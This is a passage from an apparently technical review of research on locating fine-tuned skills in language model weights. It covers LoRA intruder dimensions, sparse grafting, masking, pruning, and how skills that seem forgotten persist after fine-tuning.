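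where ε is a threshold such as 0.5. It may seem impossible for a vector to be unlike all of the xᵢ, since together they span the whole space. But in a space with n dimensions, a vector can be spread so evenly that its cosine with each of them is only 1/√n. For n = 4,096, that is 1/64.

Among the ten strongest directions of each matrix, LoRA added many new ones, called intruder dimensions, even when it reached similar accuracy to full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning added almost none and mostly made small adjustments to the existing strong directions. In Llama-2 7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256, and in a version trained on mathematics they were gone at rank 2,048. The two methods differ less in their weaker directions. In a model trained on code, they gave similar results when the researchers included those directions too.

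The difference begins with the first training step. If X contains the inputs to a layer and G is the gradient of the error with respect to its outputs, the first changes are

ΔW(full) = −ηGXᵀ

ΔW(LoRA) = −η(α/r)²GXᵀA₀ᵀA₀,

where α is a scaling factor and A₀ is the random starting value of A. The term A₀ᵀA₀ forces the change to act only on inputs along r random directions. A few directions must then carry the entire change, so they need large singular values to have enough effect. Adding one strong random direction to a pretrained matrix is enough to create an intruder dimension, because a random vector is nearly orthogonal to all the existing ones.

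Two experiments by Shuttleworth and colleagues support this explanation. Higher learning rates led to more intruders, while freezing A with equal singular values and training only B led to far fewer. Multiplying two trained matrices tends to exaggerate differences between strong and weak directions.

*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) similarly compares directions, but between W(before) and ΔW itself. It pairs them by rank, the strongest with the strongest, the second with the second, and so on. This method would therefore count a direction that is first in ΔW and third in W(before) as unaligned, whereas the test for an intruder dimension compares each vector with all the pretrained ones.

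Since intruder dimensions are new and strong, they look like the obvious place for a new skill. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to a fraction λ of its size:

W(new) = W(after) + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

They measured accuracy on the new task, and forgetting, which is how much worse the model had become at predicting text like that used in pretraining. The table shows the percentage change in each for λ = 0.3:

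| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy on the task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, whether one sentence follows from another | 1 | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| RoBERTa, whether one sentence follows from another | 8 | −1.9% | −23.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 64 | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, mathematics | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |

At rank 256, shrinking the strongest new direction in each matrix removed a third of the forgetting and had almost no effect on the skill. At the lowest ranks, shrinking it did reduce accuracy, presumably because the adapter had few other directions in which to store the skill. The reduction in forgetting was specific to intruders, since shrinking a pretrained direction of similar strength in the RoBERTa models increased forgetting.

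Training runs with more intruder dimensions also showed more forgetting, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for RoBERTa, but the number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the task. Intruders are not the only cause of forgetting, since full fine-tuning on a single task produced almost none and still usually made the models forget more than LoRA did. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each task added its own intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, which then lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model.

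## Grafting: copying 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights into RoBERTa

Changing a matrix along even one direction in weight space usually involves every weight in it. A sparse description would locate a skill more literally, as a short list of individual weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) searched for such lists in RoBERTa-Base in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They copied fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights, out of about 85 million outside the word embeddings, into the original model. The resulting model was almost as accurate as the fully fine-tuned one.

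### Choosing the weights

A mask γ has one entry per weight, which is 1 if the researcher copies the fine-tuned value and 0 if the original value stays. In the notation used for task vectors, the grafted model is

θ(graft) = γ ⊙ θ_A + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ₀ = θ₀ + γ ⊙ τ_A,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A graft is therefore the original model plus a task vector with most of its entries deleted. Here is an example with four weights:

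```
original      0.50   -0.20    0.10    0.80
fine-tuned    0.51   -0.20    0.40    0.79
mask          0       0       1       0
graft         0.50   -0.20    0.40    0.80
```

Panigrahi and colleagues call the selected weights a region, although they can be scattered all over the network. They wanted the mask with at most a given number of ones that gives the grafted model the lowest error on the task. There are far too many masks to try, and gradient descent can't switch an entry from 0 to 1 in small steps. So they let the entries take values in between:

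γ = γ_base ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ_base) ⊙ σ(S).

Here γ_base is a starting mask, S contains one adjustable number per weight, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(S) is 0.1 for a weight, its mask entry is 0.9 if the starting mask includes it and 0.1 if not. So σ(S) measures how far the search has moved each mask entry from its starting value. It begins close to zero for every weight, and a weight enters or leaves the region only if its σ(S) passes one half.

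The starting mask contained the 0.001% of weights that had changed most during fine-tuning, or about 850. The search then adjusted the mask for 100 gradient steps without training the weights any further. The mask could grow to at most 0.01% of the weights.

### Accuracy and calibration

Seven of the 13 tasks were about single texts, such as whether a review is positive or what topic a news article covers. The other six were about pairs, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model for each task on either 64 or 4,096 examples per class, using plain gradient descent on small random batches (SGD). These are the averages:

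| Tasks | Examples per class | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, graft | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single texts | 64 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 11.0 | 7.2 |
| Pairs | 64 | 73.3% | 70.6% | 25.3 | 17.5 |
| Single texts | 4,096 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Pairs | 4,096 | 84.3% | 80.9% | 13.2 | 3.6 |

(For two of the pair tasks, the score is F1, which combines how many of the true matches a model finds with how many of its matches are true.)

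The paper says that grafting recovers at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every dataset. Its results confirm this for all twelve tasks with 4,096 examples per class, but with 64 per class, three tasks reach only 93–94%: classifying questions by type, recognising paraphrases, and one of the tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another. Repeating the experiment with the small version of GPT-2 required 0.05% of the weights, and three of the twelve tasks were between 93% and 95% with 4,096 examples per class.

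Keeping 95% of the accuracy can mean keeping less than 95% of what the model learned, as with the 90% threshold for the intrinsic dimension. Grafts of randomly chosen weights show roughly where the model started:

| Task | Random graft, 0.01% | Random graft, 1% | Searched graft, 0.01% | All fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 77.8% | 78.7% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| What is a news article about? | 65.8% | 67.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% |
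| Does a text answer a question? | 50.7% | 50.7% | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (F1) | 51.6% | 51.8% | 76.3% | 79.6% |

On the third task, the searched graft reaches 96% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy but 91% of fine-tuning's improvement over the random graft. On the fourth, it reaches 88% of that improvement. This is still a large share for so few weights, and a random region a hundred times larger gives almost no improvement.

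The calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Panigrahi and colleagues sorted the answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by size. If a model is 95% confident in each of 100 answers and 85 are right, the gap is 10 points. The fine-tuned models learned to answer every training example correctly and became too confident on new ones. The grafted models couldn't fit the training data that closely, and they did only about one percentage point worse on new examples than on the training set. Their calibration error also grew steadily with the size of the graft. But the number of changed weights can't fully explain the difference, because a LoRA with 0.05% as many parameters as the model had an average calibration error of 7.3 on four tasks, compared with 2.7 for a graft of 0.05% of the weights.

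Grafts also did better on unfamiliar kinds of text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the fully fine-tuned model for the third task in the table scored 62.1%, while the graft from the same model scored 80.1%. Resetting the selected weights to their original values and training only those weights on the third task raised accuracy on that task from 84.7% to 87.4%. Accuracy on the unfamiliar task was only 66.4%, however, so the same set of weights can hold two rather different solutions.

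### Regions for different tasks

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once, then searched its weight delta for a separate region for each task, starting from an empty mask. The regions shared few weights, but the overlap was larger for similar tasks, such as judging two different collections of reviews.

Copying one task's region into the original model improved that task and a few related ones, but had little effect on the rest. The region for recognising paraphrases helped with recognising duplicate questions, but not the other way round. Copying the regions of several tasks together kept around 70% of the joint model's improvement on those tasks, and about 80% after ten further steps of adjusting the mask.

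These results show that grafting a region adds one skill without adding the others. They don't test specificity, which would require removing the region from the fine-tuned model.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, developed a simpler search. They dropped the starting mask and added a penalty on the size of the region, so that the search minimises

error of (θ₀ + σ(S) ⊙ τ_A) + λ × (sum of all entries of σ(S)).

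Grafting 1% of the weights kept 99% of fine-tuned performance on average across twelve language tasks. The overlap between the grafted regions for two tasks is the number of weights in both regions divided by the number in at least one. It was below 5% for most pairs of tasks. It was higher among four tasks about positive and negative opinions, where the changes to the shared weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

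An overlap below 5% is small but can still be well above chance. Two regions that each contain a random 1% of the weights would overlap by only about 0.5%, so an overlap of 4% would be eight times the chance level. The overlap between two regions for the same task would also be a useful comparison. Panigrahi and colleagues mention that regions found with different training sets for one task overlap a lot, but some of this may come from similar starting masks. In their joint model, a common starting mask increased the overlap even between different tasks.

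Other kinds of search have given less stable results. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) looked for weights in GPT-2 whose removal suppresses particular facts. It repeated the search with three random seeds, and removing the three resulting sets of weights together suppressed the facts much more than removing one set, so each search had found only some of the weights involved. *LoSiA* (Wang, Qi and Xu, 2025) selected important weights by their gradients during training. A small core stayed the same, but much of the selection changed as training went on.

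### The largest changes and the choice of optimiser

Panigrahi and colleagues warn that the weights that moved most during fine-tuning are a poor choice when only a few weights are copied. These weights make a good starting mask for the search, and many of them remain in the final mask, but copying them without the search gives much lower accuracy. This fits the point that a change in a weight matters only through the activations the weight multiplies. When He and colleagues tried selecting weights by movement alone, which requires no labelled examples, they used 5% of the weights instead of 1%.

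The second warning is that the main experiments used SGD as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. When the researchers fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW instead, the model learned the task about equally well, but they found no small region that made a good graft.

The likely reason is how AdamW sets its step sizes. If g is the gradient for a weight and η is the learning rate, SGD changes the weight by −ηg. AdamW changes it by about

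−ηm / √v,

where m is a running average of g and v is a running average of g². (It also shrinks the weights slightly.) Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 at every step and another has a gradient of 0.001. With η = 0.01, SGD moves them by 1 and 0.001 in 100 steps. AdamW moves both by about 1, because dividing by √v cancels the size of the gradient. Weights that barely matter for the task then move as far as those that matter a lot, and the improvement can be the sum of very many small contributions.

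Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, separated the two ways in which AdamW differs from SGD. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RL, using four optimisers, and counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. The score is an average over six tests of mathematics and science:

| Optimiser | Adapts the step to each weight | Averages past gradients | Weights changed | Score |
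|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 8.7% | 69.5% |
| RMSProp | Yes | No | 13.5% | 71.1% |
| SGD with momentum | No | Yes | 0.01% | 67.3% |
| SGD | No | No | 0.01% | 70.0% |

Adapting the step size to each weight made the change in weights hundreds of times less sparse and had no consistent effect on the score. The same skill can therefore end up in a small or large share of the weights, depending on a setting unrelated to the skill. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test grafts, and some of the sparsity comes from rounding.

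Panigrahi and colleagues could restore good sparse grafts under AdamW by adding an L1 penalty to the training objective:

error on the task + 0.001 × (sum of |θ_A − θ₀| over all weights).

If training penalizes each weight change in proportion to its size, a weight moves only if this reduces the error by more than the penalty. But the trainer then imposes the sparsity, as with TopKLoRA, so this method doesn't show where ordinary AdamW training puts the skill.

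AdamW is the standard optimiser for large language models, so RoBERTa's result after SGD doesn't show that a current model's skills fit into 0.01% of its weights. The failure under AdamW doesn't settle the question either, because when Panigrahi and colleagues trained the joint model on eight tasks with AdamW, they found small, mostly separate regions without any penalty. They suspect that having to do well on several tasks encourages the model to keep them apart. This experiment is more relevant to today's assistants, which are also trained on many tasks together, but training a small model on eight classification tasks is still very different from training an assistant.

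### Searching for a mask as a form of training

A more basic objection is that the search may build the skill from whatever numbers are in the weight delta, rather than find it there. Like training, the search uses gradient descent to reduce the error on labelled examples of the task. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), which looks for parts of pretrained models that can do a given task, describes its own mask search as supervised gradient descent.

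Selecting numbers from a list and adding them can produce a value that isn't in the list. Suppose the list is 0.9, −1.4, 2.3, −0.6 and 1.7. We can get a sum of 4 by selecting 2.3 and 1.7, or a sum of 2 by selecting 0.9, −0.6 and 1.7. With millions of arbitrary numbers, there are enough combinations to approximate almost any target.

Researchers have done this with whole networks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) introduced the term supermask for a mask that makes an untrained network perform better than chance. An untrained network recognises handwritten digits no better than guessing, even with a random mask, but a well-chosen mask raises its accuracy far above chance while leaving every remaining weight at its random starting value. Learning the mask gave 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*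 (2019) reported that part of a large untrained image network matched a smaller, fully trained one on ImageNet.

*Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as giving every weight a score and keeping only the weights with the highest scores. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores while the weights stay fixed. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used one frozen random network for thousands of tasks, each with its own mask. Because the weights were the same for every task, only the masks distinguished one skill from another.

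Selecting which weights to keep can also teach a pretrained language model a task. In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) learned masks that set some of the weights of BERT and RoBERTa to zero and left the others at their pretrained values. On eleven language tasks, the masked models did about as well as fine-tuned ones. A mask can therefore give RoBERTa a skill without fine-tuning its weights, which leaves no weight delta to search for that skill.

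The search by Panigrahi and colleagues was smaller than these, but it still processed about as many examples as the fine-tuning did. It took 100 steps of 1,024 examples each, or about 102,000 examples in all, counting repeats. Fine-tuning on a task with two classes took 16,384 steps of two to eight examples each, or between 33,000 and 131,000 in all. A mask can also hold more information than the labels. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to copy takes about 125,000 bits, while the labels of 8,192 examples in two classes contain at most 8,192 bits.

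#### Training a random set of weights

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, questioned whether the choice of weights matters at all. They picked weights at random from two of the attention matrices in each layer, froze everything else, and trained only the selected weights. They used the OPT family of language models and 1,000 training examples for each of eleven tasks. The table shows average scores, with the size of the random set as a share of the whole model:

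| Weights trained | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4% | 70.2% | 75.8% |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1% | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6% | 70.3% | 76.1% |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0% | 66.7% | 75.2% |

In the smallest model, 0.01% is about 12,500 weights, not many more than in Panigrahi's grafts, and training them gave 97% of the score from training all the weights. Random sets looked much worse in earlier research because they need unusually high learning rates, up to 0.1. On a reading task with the full training set of about 27,000 examples, though, the middle-sized model scored 81.2% with all its weights trained, 80.1% with a random 0.1% and 74.5% with a random 0.01%. Selecting whole columns of a matrix worked less well than selecting scattered weights.

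This weakens one argument of Panigrahi et al., who took the success of retraining only the selected weights as a sign that the region forms a meaningful subnetwork. Xu and Zhang's results suggest that retraining a random region of similar size might have worked nearly as well.

Other researchers have chosen where to put a skill. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) trains only the weights to which the model's outputs are least sensitive, so that learning one task disturbs the others as little as possible. If a trainer can choose which weights hold a skill, its location reveals more about the training method than about the skill.

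### What grafting adds

Unlike all these methods, grafting searches only over whether each weight keeps its original value or takes its fine-tuned one. It cannot set a weight to zero or to a new value. Random grafts of the same size fail, so a graft's success depends on which fine-tuned values it contains.

Random grafts can fail even though random masking succeeds. In full fine-tuning, each weight only has to contribute a small part of the improvement, so copying a random 0.01% of the weights copies very little of it. When only those weights are trained, they can move further to make up for the rest, and Xu and Zhang found that smaller random sets did end up further from their starting point. A failed random graft therefore shows that one particular training run put little of the skill in those weights, but a model might still learn the skill if only those weights were trained.

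The grafted models also give similar answers to the fine-tuned ones. On the question-answering task, the two gave the same answer in 88.9% of cases. If two models with accuracies of 88.0% and 84.7% made their mistakes independently, they would agree in about 76% of cases. Some of the extra agreement is to be expected of any two good models, since some examples are hard for both.

However, comparison with a random graft does not fairly answer the objection, because both grafts have the same number of weights but only one has had 100 steps of optimisation on the task. A fair comparison should control for this search as well as for size.

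Another comparison by Panigrahi and colleagues suggests that the region is not the only place where the skill can be found. They selected weights without using the weight delta, by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the original model's outputs are to each weight. On film reviews, a graft of 0.01% chosen this way scored 90.8%, close to the searched graft's 92.4%, although the two regions overlapped by only 9.2%. On the question-answering task it scored only 65.1%, but a larger graft of 0.1% scored 81.3%, compared with 86.0% for a searched graft of that size. Unless the few shared weights account for most of the accuracy, SGD had put enough of the skill into each of at least two largely different sets of weights for both to pass the sufficiency test. Neither set would then be necessary, like groups A and B in the Roman numeral example.

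### A control for the search

To test whether the search finds the skill or builds it, a researcher could run the same search, with the same data and number of steps, on a weight delta that does not contain the skill. Such a delta could come from fine-tuning the model on the same texts with randomly shuffled labels, or from shuffling the entries of the real delta within each matrix, which keeps the sizes of the changes but puts them in the wrong places. If the search still produced a good graft, it would be building the skill, but if it succeeded only with the real delta, it would be finding something that fine-tuning had put there. The random, most-moved and Fisher grafts all take their values from the real delta, so comparing against them can't distinguish the two cases.

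Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran a related control on pruning masks in *Break It Down*. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four pictures, three of which followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". They then searched for a subnetwork that could judge one half of the rule, such as whether one shape is inside the other, but not the other half. They found one in many of the networks, and removing it damaged performance on that half of the rule more than on the other.

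When they repeated the search in networks with random weights, they again found subnetworks that could judge one half of the rule and not the other. The performance of these subnetworks did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks in six comparisons with image networks, but it did in three of four comparisons with a language model.

Removing the subnetworks distinguished trained from untrained networks more often, with significant differences in three of the six image comparisons and all four language comparisons. In the untrained image networks, removal left performance at chance on both halves of the rule. This control is less demanding than it may seem, because an untrained network has no skill to lose. But the first result shows that the sufficiency test can mislead, because a search can find a working subnetwork even in an untrained network.

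A fair comparison is easier for whole layers because there are few possible choices. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copied blocks of layers from a reasoning model into an instruction-tuned one and moved a block of the same width through the network to compare positions. With individual weights, one can avoid the search by choosing them without labels, as He and colleagues did by selecting those that changed most. In the SGD runs by Mukherjee and colleagues, only about 0.01% of the weights changed noticeably, so these runs come close to a graft without any search. Copying those weights into the original model should reproduce nearly the whole trained model, provided the changes too small to be counted don't matter.

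## Pruning models whose original skills are known

Pruning removes weights from a trained model to find out which of them a skill depends on, whereas grafting adds fine-tuned weights to the original model. Pruning normally makes a model worse, but in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) brought back a skill that fine-tuning seemed to have deleted by removing just 5 to 15 neurons. They knew the models had the skill before fine-tuning because they had put it there.

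### Scoring and removing weights

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe the usual procedure. They treat all the weights going into and out of a neuron as one group, set each group to zero in turn, and measure how much the error on a chosen task changes. Then they remove the groups with the smallest effect first. In a large model this takes too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

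change in error ≈ −(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …),

where w₁, w₂, … are the weights in the group and g₁, g₂, … are their gradients. Removing a single weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 raises the error by about 0.1. Both versions consider one group at a time, so two neurons that do the same work can each look dispensable.

There may also be no set of neurons that holds only one skill. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether certain bits in a string contain an odd number of ones, with different bits for different skills. They pruned the networks to keep one skill and remove another. Pruning quickly damaged the skill they wanted to keep, and restoring it took 1,000 more training steps, which is too few to learn it from scratch. A little training often partly restored the unwanted skill as well. How entangled the two skills were depended on the random seed. Adding a penalty that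 pushes whole groups of weights towards zero separated them much better, but the penalty imposes that separation during training.

### Lottery tickets

The best-known use of pruning is Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). The hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn the task by itself, to about the same accuracy and in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin searched for such "winning tickets" in four steps:

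1. Train the whole network.
2. Set the smallest weights to zero.
3. Return the remaining weights to their values from before training.
4. Train only these weights.

Repeating the procedure and removing some of the weights each time worked best. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest error on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights did about as well as the full network. When Frankle and Carbin gave the 21% ticket new random starting values, it took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest error and was half a percentage point less accurate.

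The experiment identifies weights that are good at learning the skill. It does not show where the trained network keeps the skill, because step 3 erases what the winning ticket learned in training, and the skill comes back only in step 4. Weights outside the ticket may also have helped during training. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model on mathematics and then resetting some of its weights works better than freezing those weights from the start. The changes that are later reset seem to make learning easier, even though the final model does not need them.

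### Building a model around a known skill

Jain and colleagues tested their pruned models without retraining them. They used two kinds of transformer, the type of network behind current language models. For the first kind, they wrote a program that counts the occurrences of the letter a in a string, and used a tool called Tracr to convert it directly into weights. The second kind, with about three million weights, learned its skills from strings generated by a grammar, a set of rules that randomly replace symbols until only the letters a, b and c are left. A marker at the start of each string stated the task, such as counting a certain letter or finding its sixth occurrence.

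They then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count b's instead of a's. For the grammar models, they had varied the share of pretraining examples that gave practice with b's from 0.1% to 30%. They could also plant a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by using strings with exactly one more b than a. A model that can already count a's then only has to add one. This gives the right answer for a string with seven a's and eight b's, but it still gives eight for a string with seven a's and twelve b's.

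These are the results for a grammar model that had hardly practised counting b, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning:

| Model | Counts a | Counts b in ordinary strings | Counts b in strings with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 27.1% | – |
| Fine-tuned without the shortcut | 10.2% | 99.8% | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the shortcut in every string | 17.5% | 0% | 100% |

The 0% shows that the last model had not learned to count b's. Anyone who tested it only on strings like those it was fine-tuned on would conclude that it had, and that it had forgotten how to count a's.

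### Bringing the old skill back

To test whether the model had forgotten how to count a's, Jain and colleagues reversed the usual pruning method. They calculated the gradient of the error on counting a's and removed the neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) whose removal should reduce this error the most. In models fine-tuned on the shortcut with a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and lowered performance on the fine-tuning task. In the model built with Tracr, removing a single weight raised accuracy on counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. The pruned model still gave many different answers, so it was not just repeating a common one.

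Like the search for a graft, this search uses labelled examples of the skill. But it only makes one calculation and removes a few neurons, so it is unlikely to build a counting procedure from scratch. One weakness is that the pruning protocol does not test the removal of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. Removing neurons can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to a hidden skill. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better performance in new domains after removing the most influential neurons from one layer. Restoring the neurons' pretrained values, instead of setting them to zero, would have tested the weight delta more directly.

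Jain and colleagues also ran experiments that do not depend on pruning. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from the activations, on the output of each layer. The probes could still recover the number of a's in most of the fine-tuned models. This shows only that the activations contain the count, since a model may not use everything that a probe can recover.

A test with different task markers is more convincing. The model learned three markers for counting, two of which occurred only with the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b's with the third marker. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when the prompt contained the third marker, but it counted them perfectly with either of the other two if b had been common enough in pretraining. The weights were the same in both tests, so fine-tuning had not deleted the skill of counting a's.

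#### Relearning

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models on the old task again. The models relearned to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if b had been rare. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The difference between the last two is not large, but the comparison is strict, because a model that can count b's already has most of what it needs to count a's. Even training a model to answer with the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for a's did not slow relearning much.

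They repeated this with language models of 91 million weights that write children's stories. After fine-tuning the models to stop writing stories with a twist, they trained them on such stories again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
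| Also given requests for a twist, followed by stories without one | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw a twist in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once known how to write twists had a clear advantage after 30 steps and none after 3,000. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably small. Donoway and colleagues associate quick relearning with eliciting an existing skill, so this result suggests that the ability to write twists had survived.

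### The switch and the skill

Jain and colleagues use the word "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning made. If f is the old skill, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a simple function, such as adding one. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the skills from pretraining and usually adds a wrapper around them.

This matters for the search for a skill in the weight delta. Suppose a model counts a's with a million weights and then adds a number c, which is zero at first:

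output = f(x) + c.

Fine-tuning on the shortcut sets c to one and leaves the million weights unchanged, so the weight delta has a single nonzero entry. Copying this entry into the original model produces the new behaviour, and taking it out of the fine-tuned model removes that behaviour without harming anything else. A randomly chosen entry does neither. The entry therefore passes all four tests, although it contains nothing about counting. That skill is in f, whose weights fine-tuning did not change.

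When applied to a weight delta, the four tests can therefore locate the change in behaviour without locating the skill it relies on. Adding the delta to a model that lacks the older skill would be one way to tell the two apart. For example, setting c to one in a network that cannot count would not make it count. A wrapper could also explain why grafting 0.01% of the weights is sometimes enough, just as elicitation explains why 13 parameters are enough for TinyLoRA.

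### When fine-tuning changes the skill itself

How much of the old skill remained depended on the learning rate and on the pretraining data. These are more results for the grammar models, again after 10,000 steps, for fine-tuning without the shortcut:

| Share of b in pretraining | Learning rate | Counts a | Counts b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 0.00001 | 97.5% | 100% |
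| 30% | 0.0001 | 14.7% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 29.0% | 51.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 10.2% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 9.5% | 100% |

A model that had practised counting b's had little to learn, and it kept both skills at low learning rates. If it had hardly practised, it stopped counting a's correctly in its answers at every learning rate. When the learning rate was also higher, the number of a's was harder to recover with probes, so in these models fine-tuning had done more than change which skill the model used.

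The damage is more directly visible in the models built with Tracr. One contained a program that sorts the letters of a string in its first layer and reads off the fifth largest in its last. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning left the sorting intact and changed only the step that reads off the letter, and accuracy reached 91.1%. At 0.001, it distorted the sorting, and accuracy was 28.5%. At 0.1, the sorting was also distorted but accuracy rose to 99.3%, so the model had apparently found another solution. In the counting model, fine-tuning at 0.1 damaged the original skill so much that training at a low learning rate did not revive it.

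#### Fast suppression and slow loss

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the effect of the learning rate. They pretrained transformers on a grammar in which every symbol has six possible expansions, then fine-tuned them on strings that use only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the other three, but still processed them like the permitted ones when they appeared in the input. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

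Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, which, like AdamW, moves each weight by about the learning rate η at every step. If all steps go in the same direction, a weight moves by about ηt in t steps. If the directions are random, most steps cancel out and it moves by only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is then

d/η for steps in one direction, and (d/η)² for random steps.

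Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a directed change happen three times sooner and a random one nine times sooner. In the experiments, the time until the models stopped using the deleted expansions scaled like a directed change, and the time until they could no longer process them scaled like a random one. The old behaviour disappears because training pushes against it, but the skill behind it is lost as random steps accumulate. By these rules, a tenfold increase in the learning rate, as between the rows of the table above, would make the models lose the skill a hundred times sooner.

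The same experiments show that the content of a weight delta depends on when training stops. Early in training, most of the change serves the new behaviour. Later, the model has almost finished learning the behaviour, but its weights keep drifting, which adds changes to the delta that the behaviour does not need. When Luo and colleagues added a pull towards the pretrained weights, the model could keep its old skill and stopped using the deleted expansions just as quickly as without it.

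They found a similar pattern in an eight-layer model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had stopped writing French, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that step. Until then, a little training on French restored the language at once. Afterwards, the model relearned it much less readily. They also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to prefer one way of formatting code, and saw the two stages only in some cases.

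### Hidden skills in larger language models

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, looked for the switch in the weight delta itself. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on documents containing new facts, and its recall of previously known facts collapsed. They then removed the strongest singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, from the weight delta of every matrix in the model's layers. This largely undid the collapse, but removing a random rank-one matrix of the same size made no difference.

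Their explanation is that the new answers have something in common, so fine-tuning makes all of them more likely, whatever the question. Suppose that, for the capital of France, the model scores Paris at 5, Rome at 3 and an unrelated company name at 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to the score of every company name, the model answers with the company name, which now scores 6, although it still scores Paris above Rome. Because the increase is the same for all questions, much of it comes from one direction in each matrix. Removing that direction also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had learned some of them, the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited one with equal accuracy on the new facts.

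In one experiment, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. The old facts came back without any edit as training continued, because the common push no longer helped once the model had learned each new fact individually. In another, the facts were about real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the push remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden until Palit and colleagues removed the push. In both experiments, the model also slowly lost some old facts, and the edit did not restore these. A higher learning rate deepened the initial collapse in their smaller models, so some of the damage from high learning rates may be reversible.

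Other work on language models also suggests that skills that seem lost may only be hidden. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that mathematical ability that seemed lost returned after brief training on chat responses from non-mathematical sources. This is stronger evidence than relearning from examples of the old task, because the chat responses teach little mathematics. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) summarises several studies as finding that fine-tuning mainly changes which inputs activate an ability. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites evidence that lower learning rates do less damage to a model's general abilities.

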